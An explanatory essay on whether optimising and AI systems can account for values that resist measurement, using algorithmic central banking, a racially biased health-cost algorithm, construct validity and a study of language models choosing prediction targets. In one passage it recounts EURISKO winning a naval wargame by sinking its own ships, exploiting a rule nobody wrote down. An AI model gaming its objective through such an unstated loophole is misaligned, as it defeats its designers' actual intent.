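# Can AI systems represent values that resist measurement, such as the public cost of inflation or the legitimacy of a policy?

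## What an optimising system is told to pursue

Public bodies use computer systems to forecast, rank and recommend policies. Each system works toward a target its designers have written down, usually as a number, but much of what people care about in public policy is hard to express as a number. Inflation frustrates people as well as costing them money. A policy can have good results while citizens doubt the legitimacy of the body behind it, meaning its right to decide for them. Whether an AI system can take account of such values has become a practical question in monetary policy, because several writers now want to automate the central bank's job of setting interest rates to influence prices and employment.

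On 26 November 2026 the New York Times published an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, under the headline "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots". *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported with approval that Mallaby wrote "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" and called the system Milton. The Fed is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The name Milton recalls the economist Milton Friedman, who had much the same idea decades earlier.

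In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that the Fed should have let the quantity of money grow by a steady 3 percent a year. He said the Fed would then have become a modest accounting agency, and more people would have noticed that they could "replace it with a computer". *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007) reproduces one of his last interviews, in which he still liked the idea. Friedman conceded that a wise human manager would sometimes, though rarely, do better than the machine, but added that "it depends very much on how the computer is programmed."

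Friedman's computer would have carried out one fixed instruction, and Friedman had already done the weighing when he chose it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made a related proposal, urging the Fed to adopt a transparent rule that ties its decisions to economic indicators. An optimising system, by contrast, searches for the interest rate that best serves a goal its designers have given it.

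American law gives the Fed goals that an optimising system could not use as written. It names maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Orphanides (2024) writes that the Fed cannot achieve all three at once, and that such a mandate "requires operational interpretation" before any strategy can follow. Even "stable prices" needs a number, which the Fed has set at 2 percent inflation. The Business Times column *Time for Warsh to be himself* calls that figure arbitrary and, if anything, too high, but mentions investors who would like to raise it. Somebody would have to settle these questions before an optimising system could choose an interest rate.

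### What central banks use AI for now

Present practice is much more modest. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, told the G20 governments in *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) that central banks use AI to compile statistics, analyse the economy to support monetary policy, oversee payment systems and supervise banks.

The best-documented case in monetary policy comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. In *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) explain that ECB staff have used a machine-learning model in preparing decisions since the end of 2022. The model is a quantile regression forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into finer and finer groups, for instance by how fast wages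 were rising and then by whether firms expected to raise their prices. To make a forecast, the program finds the groups that best match present conditions and collects the inflation rates that followed in those past periods. It keeps all of these outcomes, not just their average, so it can give a range as well as a central figure. The ECB's version uses 60 variables covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions.

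ECB economists then compare this range with their official projection. If the projection sits near or below the bottom of the range, they treat that as a sign that inflation may turn out higher than projected. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025 the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and core inflation (which excludes energy and food) did come out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. One year is a short test, and two of the four economists who report it also helped to develop the model. But the model only adds a risk assessment to the material that goes to the ECB's Governing Council, which sets the rate.

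Other central banks mostly apply AI to text. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes how the Danish central bank analyses job advertisements to track demand for particular skills, and how the Romanian central bank turns financial news into a sentiment index. Surveys differ on how widely central banks use AI. Most of their economics departments now supplement traditional models with machine learning or AI, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. But in a November 2025 survey, reported in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, more than 60 percent of central bank respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations. Both findings could be true if analysts began using AI before it was adopted in core operations.

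### Objective function, proxy, weight, constraint

A small example shows the parts of a target. A town owns ten buses and runs two lines, one through the centre and one to an outlying estate. The council wants residents to get where they need to go. Nobody can count that directly, but the ticket machines count trips, so the council has a scheduling program maximise the number of trips. Trips are a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people want. The formula that the program makes as large as possible is the **objective function**. (Where designers write the formula as something to make small, such as an error or a cost, they call it a loss function.)

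Suppose that each bus carries 400 trips a day in the centre and 100 on the estate line. If *x* buses serve the estate, the objective function is

400(10 − *x*) + 100*x*

Each bus moved to the estate reduces the total by 300 trips. The program therefore sets *x* to zero, which gives the town 4,000 trips a day but leaves the estate without a bus.

The council may decide that a trip from the estate should count for more, since people there have fewer other ways to travel. It then multiplies the second term by a **weight**, a number that says how much one term of the objective counts against another:

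400(10 − *x*) + 100*wx*

The program's choice switches at a weight of 4, so a weight of 3 changes nothing and a weight of 5 sends all ten buses to the estate. The change would be less abrupt on real bus lines, because each extra bus on a line attracts fewer new passengers than the one before, but a weight that looks like a technical setting can still decide who gets the service.

Alternatively, the council can impose a **constraint**, a limit that a solution must respect no matter how much breaking it would improve the objective. If the council requires at least two buses on the estate line, the program assigns exactly two. This lowers the proxy from 4,000 trips to 3,400.

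Suppose a woman on the estate has stopped visiting her sister in the evenings because the last bus leaves at six. The ticket machines record only the trips people take, so the data doesn't include the visits she gave up, and neither the formula nor the constraint refers to evenings. Those visits are an **omitted value**, meaning something people care about that has no term, weight or constraint in the system's target.

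Designers often leave out a constraint because it seems too obvious to write down. In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Danielsson describes EURISKO, a 1980s AI program that beat human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet more manoeuvrable. Human admirals know without being told that they may not do this, but nobody had given the program that rule.

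A proxy can also stop tracking what it stands for while its formula stays the same, as Friedman himself found. When American banks began to pay interest on new kinds of deposit in the early 1980s, people wanted to hold about 11 percent more money, by his estimate, for reasons that had little to do with future spending. He told Congress that he had therefore taken 8 percent off the official money figures before using them to forecast inflation. A computer programmed to keep the official figure growing at 3 percent would have needed somebody to make that correction.

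### Forecasting, recommending, deciding

The number of value judgements the designers must supply depends on the system's job. A forecasting system needs the fewest, but its designers must still choose what to forecast. Core inflation, for example, leaves out food and energy, which households have to buy. If the system is to report a single figure, the designers must also decide whether forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high. The ECB's model largely avoids this second choice by reporting a range, so the Governing Council can decide for itself how much to worry about the upper end.

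A system that recommends an interest rate needs weights for its aims, because almost any rate favours one aim over another. The best-known formula for recommending a rate is the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, which uses inflation and the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap cannot be observed directly, so economists estimate it, and over three decades their real-time estimates missed by 1.2 percentage points on average, according to Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations*. Officials can allow for such errors and weigh considerations that the formula omits. Taylor often reminds people that central banks should not follow his rule mechanically, but should be able to explain why they depart from it, according to a Hoover Institution text on strategy reviews.

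When a system makes the decision itself, everything that ought to count has to be in its objective or constraints before it runs, because nobody will add what is missing afterwards. This is hard in a crisis, where, Danielsson argues, human decision makers "might have to set their own objectives" because the event is so unlike earlier ones. He was writing in July 2023, and some of his remarks about what AI cannot do are now out of date. For example, he doubted that any AI could reproduce a group decision among people with different outlooks, but the economist Tara Sinclair has since used AI personas to simulate the Fed's internal deliberations. Diggle and Bartholomew (2025) discuss this research with her in *Can AI simulate the Fed?* Danielsson's point about objectives still holds, because even a more capable optimiser has to get its objective from somewhere.

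A system that only recommends policy can end up deciding it without anyone choosing the change. If a committee accepts every recommendation for years, the weights in the system's formula determine policy.

Better data would help with all three jobs. An essay in The Wall Street Journal argues that AI will make central banks more accurate, because inflation readings now arrive weeks late and statisticians revise employment figures months afterwards. That seems right, but a central banker with perfect and immediate figures would still have to judge how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation.

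### Four reasons for calling a value non-quantitative

People call a value "non-quantitative" for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

**Nobody has measured it.** Social unrest was long absent from the data that central banks monitor. Araujo and colleagues report that researchers at the Federal Reserve Board now study it using a database that tracks news coverage around the world. News coverage is only a proxy for unrest, and a poor one where the press is weak or censored. Still, this obstacle is practical, and effort and money can reduce it.

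Statistical offices publish figures for both inflation and employment, but people disagree about how much each should count. In a speech, Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, describes how some now urge the ECB to "place greater weight on employment alongside price stability" (Schnabel, 2026). She responds by citing the damage done by the inflation surge after the pandemic, which hit people with low incomes hardest and deepened distrust of institutions. Better statistics would inform this argument without ending it, because the two sides could agree on every figure and still want different interest rates.

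A value may share no unit with the other values at stake. A planned road, for example, would save drivers 20,000 hours a year and would run through an old burial ground. Planners can count both the hours and the graves, but they may have no rate for converting one into the other, and some families of the people buried there would reject the idea of such a rate. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them, though they disagree about whether any values are incommensurable.

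**Some values concern how a decision is made, whatever the results.** Friedman told Congress that it was intolerable for unelected people to have the power to create a major inflation or recession, and that he objected to this "entirely aside from the economic effects". A forecast of inflation cannot answer that objection, since a committee with a perfect record would still be unelected. Pollsters can measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a body has the right to decide for them, but not whether it has that right. A central bank could raise its poll ratings with an advertising campaign and have no better claim to its powers than before. Friedman's fixed rule would have avoided the objection by removing discretion altogether. An optimising system that chose the rate afresh at each meeting would still face it, because the discretion would move to the machine and the people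 who wrote its objective.

A single value can belong under several of these headings. The public cost of inflation includes worry and lost trust, which economists have only partly measured. It also includes losses to different households, and people disagree about how much weight each household's losses should get. A designer who treats the whole cost as a gap in the data will measure the worry and lost trust but overlook the disagreement about weighting.

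### Three meanings of "represent"

The word "represent" is similarly ambiguous. In one sense, a system represents a value when it has data on it. The ECB's model has data on wages, which matter a great deal to the people who earn them, but it uses them to predict inflation. In 2025, wages were among the main reasons for revisions to the ECB's projections for core inflation. The model treats a pay rise as a cost pressure and does not count it as a benefit to anyone.

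In another sense, a system represents a value when it has a concept of it, at least in the sense that it can recognise cases and use the word correctly. Language models have made this much easier. When BIS researchers retrained general language models on central bankers' speeches and research papers, accuracy at interpreting monetary terms rose from between 50 and 60 percent to about 90 percent. Cingari (2026) reports in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* that the German central bank has a model called MILA that evaluates the communications of euro area central banks. A model like this may be able to explain what legitimacy means and sort speeches by whether they appeal to it without having any effect on the interest rate.

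The last sense, in which the value affects the choice, matters most to the people affected by the decision. It means that the system would choose differently if the value were at stake. A term in the objective, a weight or a constraint can produce this effect, as can an official who reads the recommendation and changes it. A value can affect the choice without being represented in the other two senses. The town's scheduling program has no data on why people on the estate need to travel and no concept of isolation, but the estate has two buses every day because the council made that number a constraint.

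## How a value gets into a model, or is left out

In the bus example, there were only a few choices, and the council made them all itself. Most real systems involve a longer series of choices, made by people who may never meet. A value can enter the system or drop out at any of these choices.

One of the best-documented cases is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Outsiders can rarely study these products, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had this algorithm's input data, its scores, and the objective its makers had given it (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019).

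### From a goal to a target variable

The designers and their clients first choose which problem the system will solve. The hospitals ran programs that gave patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospitals wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most. To find those patients, they would have had to estimate how each person would fare with and without the program. They instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so they only had to predict need, which is easier. The assumption is plausible, but adopting it is also a moral choice, because it puts a very sick patient whom the program can hardly help ahead of a less sick patient whom it could help a great deal.

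The choice of problem sometimes matters more than anything that follows. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how American universities calculate the smallest discount that will persuade an applicant to enrol. A university can split one poor student's $20,000 scholarship among four richer students who will pay the rest of their fees, and gain, by one estimate, $240,000 over four years. A university that instead asked how to admit the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would reach a different answer, even with equally good analysis.

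Designers next choose the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. No hospital database records "need for care", but insurance claims show what each patient cost, so the manufacturer trained its model to predict the next year's medical costs. It could instead have chosen only the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which the programs mainly try to prevent, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Designers routinely make such substitutions. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy and predicts who will miss a payment.

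The designers also need past cases to train the model. Each case has a label, the recorded value of the target variable, and the model learns from the labels even when they are flawed. American courts use the COMPAS tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), COMPAS's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The labels therefore count false arrests and miss any crime that led to no arrest. Testing the model may not reveal the problem because, as Passi and Barocas point out, test cases are usually labeled the same way as training cases.

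### Weights, and the weight of zero

A designer who wants several things at once has to decide how much each should count. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) applies this to accuracy, which is an average over people. A designer who maximises accuracy gives everyone equal weight, which is also a decision about how to distribute value among them.

Economists can also infer the weights behind a ranking. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) estimates how much each household would gain from a program and compares those gains with the order in which the program serves people. If households that would gain little come before households that would gain a lot, the policy implicitly values the first group more.

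A value that the formula leaves out has a weight too. Suppose a hospital has one place left in its program. Ann has a predicted cost of $35,000 and three chronic conditions, while Bea has a predicted cost of $34,000 and five. If illness counts as well as cost, each woman's score is

cost + *w* × (number of conditions)

Bea gets the place if *w* is more than $500. If the formula contains only cost, Ann gets it, even if Bea has fifteen conditions. Leaving illness out gives the same ranking as setting *w* to zero, so illness counts for nothing, even though the designers may feel that they have taken no position on it. If the zero were written into the formula, a doctor could at least see it and object.

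Omitting a value from a model's target doesn't always harm that value. Sick people cost more on average, so a ranking by cost still selects many of them. But the formula doesn't protect the value where it diverges from the target, and theorists have proved that under certain assumptions the harm can be severe.

Some values are hard to add to a system because its output cannot express them. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) discusses a child-welfare tool that recommends a level of foster care. Staff then look for foster parents with the resources to provide it. The paper quotes an account of a boy who needed to be with his family and to have his own culture, and a level of care cannot express either need.

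### Constraints, error measures and overrides

A constraint can protect a value that has no term in the objective, provided it limits the right thing. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm excluded race from the model's inputs, but this did not ensure equal treatment because the problem came from the target, the quantity the model was trained to predict.

Designers then need an error measure to choose the best model. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A manufacturer that had switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse, even if its product had found sicker patients.

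Somebody must also decide who may override the output. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified for the program automatically. Doctors received more information about other patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. They got no such prompt for patients with lower scores, so they were least likely to catch an error when the algorithm had badly underestimated someone.

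*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research on a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports about children who may be at risk. The tool's recommendations were racially biased, and workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes.

### The health-care algorithm in numbers

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in patients whom the algorithm had scored as equally needy. At the 97th percentile of scores, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

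To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then checked the scores against what patients had cost, and the bias almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers looked to other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, the hospitals had spent less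 on Black patients who were just as ill, and an accurate prediction of spending reproduced that difference.

To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table shows who each model placed in its top 3 percent.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
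|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly on the usual measures of prediction, and a designer could defend any of the three targets. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

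The doctors' overrides did much less to raise the share of Black patients in the program than a change of target would have. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9 percent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the same model and inputs but trained it to predict an index that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Somebody still had to decide how much weight the index should give to health relative to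 cost.

### Construct validity

Social scientists call a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as need for care or a teacher's effectiveness, a construct. They have long used the term **construct validity** for the extent to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea into the study of algorithms because, they argue, computer scientists tend to treat a concept and its measure as the same thing, and so have no way to notice when the two differ.

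Validity differs from reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. One experienced New York teacher, rated on changes in his students' test scores, received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so that measure was unreliable. The cost predictions had a different fault, since they could be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong thing.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and several of them show where cost fails as a measure of need. Cost has face validity, meaning that it looks plausible, because sick people tend to cost more. It does worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover the whole concept and nothing else, because cost also reflects how easily a person can get care. It fails on discriminant validity. A measure should not track something unrelated to its concept, and these scores tracked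 race in a way that health could not explain. Predictive validity requires a measure to predict other things related to the concept, so patients with equal predicted costs should have been about equally healthy, but were not.

Another aspect, convergent validity, is the extent to which a measure agrees with established measures of the same concept. Agreement can be falsely reassuring when the measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. A health-cost algorithm would likewise agree with most of its competitors.

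*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns one of these aspects into a test for finished algorithms. The paper warns against picking one acceptable proxy and grading the algorithm as though that proxy were the real goal. The result depends heavily on which proxy the evaluator picks, and an algorithm can pass such an evaluation while closely tracking something it should not predict, such as race.

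People disagree about what some constructs mean, and a better measure cannot settle those disagreements. Jacobs and Wallach argue, for example, that researchers who dispute which formula for fairness is correct are mostly disagreeing about values. They think researchers should say so openly, because the people affected can seldom follow a mathematical argument. People can disagree about legitimacy in the same way.

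### How teams choose a target in practice

Passi and Barocas found that the choice of target can be more haphazard than its importance would suggest. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet company, which they call DataVector. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its project manager asked for better-quality leads.

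The business staff defined a good lead as a person the dealer could finance. Few dealers reported whom they had financed, so the data scientists could not train a model on that outcome. They had credit scores for about a tenth of the leads, but only as rough ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the task became predicting who scored above 500. The models did little better than chance for people close to that line, and the company halted the project.

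Each version of the task would have served different people. Matching leads to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of a loan, but it would have carried over any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The 500 line might have introduced dealers to customers they had previously ignored, but people below it might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not say which version is better. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics, and that the target depended far more on the available data and the price of buying more. This was one commercial project, which they chose because the changes of target were easy to see, but they observed much the same in the company's other projects.

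Interviews in education and health care suggest that the pattern is wider. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) spoke to fifteen data scientists, who wanted targets that were simple, easy to predict, usable in other settings and affordable, as well as valid. When a target failed on one of these criteria, they often swapped it for another or combined several outcomes. Some gave up the project if nothing worked. Their methods were often inventive, but they had to work with existing data, which puts a value that nobody has recorded at a disadvantage.

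Public bodies are also tempted to use whatever data they have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how schools may count graduations to judge academic success, and hospitals may count readmissions to judge the quality of care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention evidence that readmission rates penalise hospitals with many poor patients. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), an outside audit found that a Chilean system meant to identify children at risk relied on variables tied to poverty instead of safety.

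### When a language model chooses the target

Analysts can now ask a language model to write a whole predictive model and choose its target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how well this works in child welfare, health care and job training when past decisions have changed the outcomes in the data.

A child-welfare hotline worker deciding whether to send an investigator to a family needs to know how much danger the child would be in if nobody stepped in. But the records include families who were investigated and helped. Where the help worked, the records show no further trouble, so a model trained on all the records learns that such families are low-risk. It may then steer help away from the families who benefit from it.

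In symbols, let *X* be what the worker knows when the call comes in, *Y* whether someone reports the child again within six months, and *Y*(0) whether someone would do so if nobody investigated. The worker needs

E[*Y*(0) | *X*]

which is the expected outcome without an investigation. A model trained on every record estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under whatever the agency used to do. One remedy is to train only on families whom the agency did not investigate. This works if *X* includes everything that influenced both the agency's decision and the outcome, and if the agency left some families of every kind without an investigation.

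Zhang and Coston gave this task to eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, thirty times for each version of the instructions in each field. Without a hint, the six models they tested in August 2026 never produced suitable code for child welfare or health care. Five newer models, tested in September, succeeded in 23 percent of child-welfare attempts, 2 percent of health-care attempts and 78 percent of job-training attempts. The job-training rate may be higher because researchers have written so much about that dataset. When the instructions explained in plain language how past decisions affect outcomes, the newer models succeeded in 1,345 of 1,350 attempts.

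The newer models often described the problem but did not fix it. This happened in 57 percent of the child-welfare responses to prompts without a hint, although most of those responses warned that the code predicted outcomes under past practice. An analyst who used the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

The study used synthetic or altered data, and another language model did most of the grading, with checks by one author. The correct target in the health-care task was cost without the program, though Zhang and Coston acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure of need. So a model could get full marks and still repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues had found.

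Analysts may not catch such errors. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned preferences to the AI agents that expert analysts were using. The analysts went along with their agent in 86 percent of choices, such as which outcome measure to use and which population to target.

### Whether designers only implement other people's goals

Designers can reasonably reply that they are not elected, and that a hospital or government that wants a prediction has the right to say what it is for. They should therefore carry out the client's goal and keep their own values out of it. The health-care manufacturer could add that its clients' programs were partly meant to save money, and that the rest of the industry also predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice to predict cost reasonable.

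The reply is strongest where the client did decide. The hospitals wanted to find patients with complex needs, and they set the score at which enrolment became automatic. Sometimes the law fixes the goal, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes, and designers then have much less choice. But the same paper observes that people often leave their goals unstated, and that an admissions committee gains discretion by keeping its goals vague. In such cases, the designer cannot simply implement the client's goal, because the client has avoided defining it.

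Even a sincere client usually doesn't specify a target variable. The manager at DataVector's subsidiary asked for "quality", and analysts and data scientists settled on the credit score of 500, working with the data they had. In the health-care case, the stated goal was to find patients with complex needs, and the manufacturer chose cost as the target. Clients are even less likely to discuss the choice of labels and error measure. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research that found that developers' design decisions in Allegheny County also acted as policy choices outside democratic oversight.

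To avoid replacing the hospital's values with their own, designers could train a model on each plausible target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and ask the hospital which of the resulting lists of patients it wants.

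## What a central bank's model minimises

Monetary economists, unlike the makers of most commercial algorithms, publish their targets. Much of their work starts from the same short loss function, which the central bank tries to make as small as possible:

L = (π − π*)² + λ*x*²

Here π is inflation, π* is the inflation target and *x* is the output gap, in percent. The first term grows as inflation moves away from its target, and the second, weighted by λ (lambda), grows as output moves away from the level the economy can sustain.

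The bank cannot choose inflation and output separately. When it raises interest rates, people borrow and spend less, so output falls, and firms then raise their prices more slowly. Suppose the inflation target is 2 percent and a jump in energy prices has pushed inflation to 5 percent. Under policy A, the bank accepts 5 percent inflation and keeps output where it is. Under policy B, it raises interest rates until inflation falls to 3 percent, which leaves output 3 percent below its sustainable level.

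| Policy | Inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 | 3² = 9 |
| B | 3% | −3 | 1² + λ × (−3)² = 1 + 9λ |

The two losses are equal when λ is 8/9. With λ at 0.8, a program would choose B and put people out of work, but with λ at 1 it would choose A and leave everyone with 5 percent inflation.

The size of λ also depends on the units. If the bank tracked unemployment instead of output, and each point of unemployment corresponded to two points of output, λ would need to be four times as large to express the same preference.

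### What the squares assume

Because misses are squared, an inflation miss of three points adds nine times as much to the loss as a miss of one point, so the formula favours compromise. When λ is 8/9, A and B both have a loss of 9, but a policy halfway between them, with inflation at 4 percent and a gap of −1.5, has a loss of 6.

Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a boom that takes output 3 percent above its sustainable level costs as much as a slump that takes it 3 percent below. Michl and Rowthorn (2023), in *Optimal Inflation Targeting with Anchoring*, object that this treats high employment as a harm, when it puts workers in a good position to bargain. They keep the square for inflation, because large spikes cause distress and very low inflation makes a central bank less effective. But they count extra output as a benefit:

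F = β*A*(*t*)(π − π*)² − *x*

In this version β is the weight on inflation, and *A*(*t*) raises the penalty the longer the bank misses its target, because people may then stop believing in the target. With this formula alone, the bank would have an incentive to create booms, so Michl and Rowthorn add a ceiling on output. They also add a floor, to stop the bank from deliberately creating unnecessary unemployment. If the bank set the floor at the sustainable level of output, it could not choose policy B.

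Michl and Rowthorn think a bank can maintain such a floor because inflation partly corrects itself when people trust the target. If the gap between inflation and a 2 percent target halved each year, inflation of 5 percent would fall to 3.5 percent and then to 2.75 percent without a slump. They assume this trust exists, based on earlier research. They accept that the floor will sometimes be untenable. It would be hard to defend if people had stopped believing in the target.

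### Where λ comes from

Some economists derive λ from a model of household welfare. Households in the model gain from consuming goods and lose from working, and the economists look for the policy that leaves them best off. The quadratic loss is then a simple approximation to welfare, and the structure of the model economy determines λ.

In the basic model, inflation is costly because firms cannot all change their prices at once. Suppose two bakeries make the same loaf at the same cost, and prices in general rise by 5 percent. One bakery has raised its price and the other has not yet. Customers go to the cheaper bakery, although its bread takes just as much flour and labour to make. The economy then produces too much of one bakery's bread and too little of the other's, a waste that stable prices would have prevented.

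The more readily customers switch, the greater the waste and the smaller λ should be. Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford used a model of this kind in the late 1990s. In *Monetary Policy Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Rommeswinkel and Hao (2025) describe the pair's results as favouring an emphasis on price stability.

Debortoli, Kim and colleagues (2019) also used household welfare as their standard in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, but they found that economic activity should have a high weight, sometimes higher than inflation. One reason is that customers switch less readily in their model, so inflation causes less waste. The other is that steadying economic activity also steadies other things that affect welfare. Part of their λ therefore reflects things the short formula leaves out, for which output is a proxy. In an earlier version, *Designing a Simple Loss Function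 for the Fed*, Lindé, Kim and colleagues reported that a formula using wage growth and hours worked came even closer to household welfare.

The bank in the example would choose policy A if λ were 1 or more, and policy B if it put a strong emphasis on stable prices. Economists who derive λ from welfare disagree partly about facts, such as how customers respond to prices, so better evidence could narrow their disagreement.

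The law can also set priorities. BSE's *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, which summarises work by Debortoli and colleagues, contrasts the ECB, whose primary objective is price stability, with the Fed, which has a dual mandate of employment and stable prices. *Designing a simple loss mandate for the Fed* dates this mandate to 1977 and notes that the Fed promised a balanced approach to the two goals when it announced an explicit inflation target in 2012. A balanced approach could mean a λ of 1 on output or a λ of 1 on unemployment. These are different policies, and who has the right to choose between them is a question of legitimacy.

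### What the welfare calculation leaves out

In Rommeswinkel and Hao's version of the model, an outcome consists of the goods people consume and the hours they work, so inflation can hurt people only by changing one or the other. In the model, a pensioner who lies awake worrying about her heating bill but buys the same things as before has lost nothing, even though surveys can record her worry.

The simplest models also contain only one typical household. If output falls by 3 percent, that household works and consumes a little less. In a real slump, most people keep their jobs and some lose theirs, but the model leaves out this difference. Other models let households differ. In *A primer on optimal policy projections*, Dengler, Gerke and colleagues (2024) describe calculations run with such a model at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. A model of this kind can show who loses, but it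 can't determine how much each loss should count.

Rommeswinkel and Hao raise a more basic problem, which is that data on people's choices do not show how much a given loss hurts one person compared with another. Economists need to know this to add up welfare. Rommeswinkel and Hao therefore rank policies by how much control consumers have over what they consume, which requires only a prediction of behaviour. With realistic numbers, their method still favours a policy almost entirely devoted to stable prices, so the emphasis on prices seems better supported than its critics might expect. But they kept the assumption that firms change their prices only now and then, so they did not test whether the model has the right costs of inflation.

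Michl and Rowthorn doubt that the formula measures welfare at all. They point out that it penalises inflation that is too low as much as inflation that is too high, and that the costs of inflation economists usually list, such as the trouble people take to avoid holding cash, look minimal. They find the formula more believable as a description of central bankers, who hear complaints from financiers when inflation is too high and from workers' representatives when it is too low.

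### Programs that learn an interest-rate rule

Software for minimising such a loss has existed for years. The Bundesbank (2023) describes "optimal policy projections", which start from the interest rates that financial markets expect. A program then calculates how far the central bank should depart from those rates to fulfil its mandate.

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, had a program learn, by trial and error, a rule for setting the interest rate. They first built an artificial economy by using American data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and the output gap respond to each other and to the interest rate. The program then repeatedly set the interest rate in this economy. After each move it received a reward, which was higher the closer inflation and the output gap were to their targets, and it gradually adjusted its rule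 to increase its rewards.

In a replay of those two decades, every learned rule did better than the usual formulas and the Fed's actual decisions. The best ones cut the central bank's loss by more than 43 percent. But the replay assumes people would have behaved the same way under a different rule. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge this objection, which the economist Robert Lucas made famous in 1976. They also tried their simpler rules in eleven other models of the economy, where they generally kept conditions steadier than the usual formulas did. Their main data stop in mid-2007, before the financial crisis.

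The loss function itself defines the 43 percent improvement. Hinterlang and Tänzer use "optimal" to mean optimal for a given mandate, which need not be best for households. The program learned when to raise and lower interest rates, but its reward already set the relative importance of inflation and output. With a different weight, it would probably have learned a different rule, and its designers might have reported an equally large improvement.

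### Inferring the weight from past decisions

A designer who does not want to choose λ could try to infer it from a central bank's past decisions. If a committee picks B over A in the earlier example, its λ must be below 8/9, and further choices would narrow the range.

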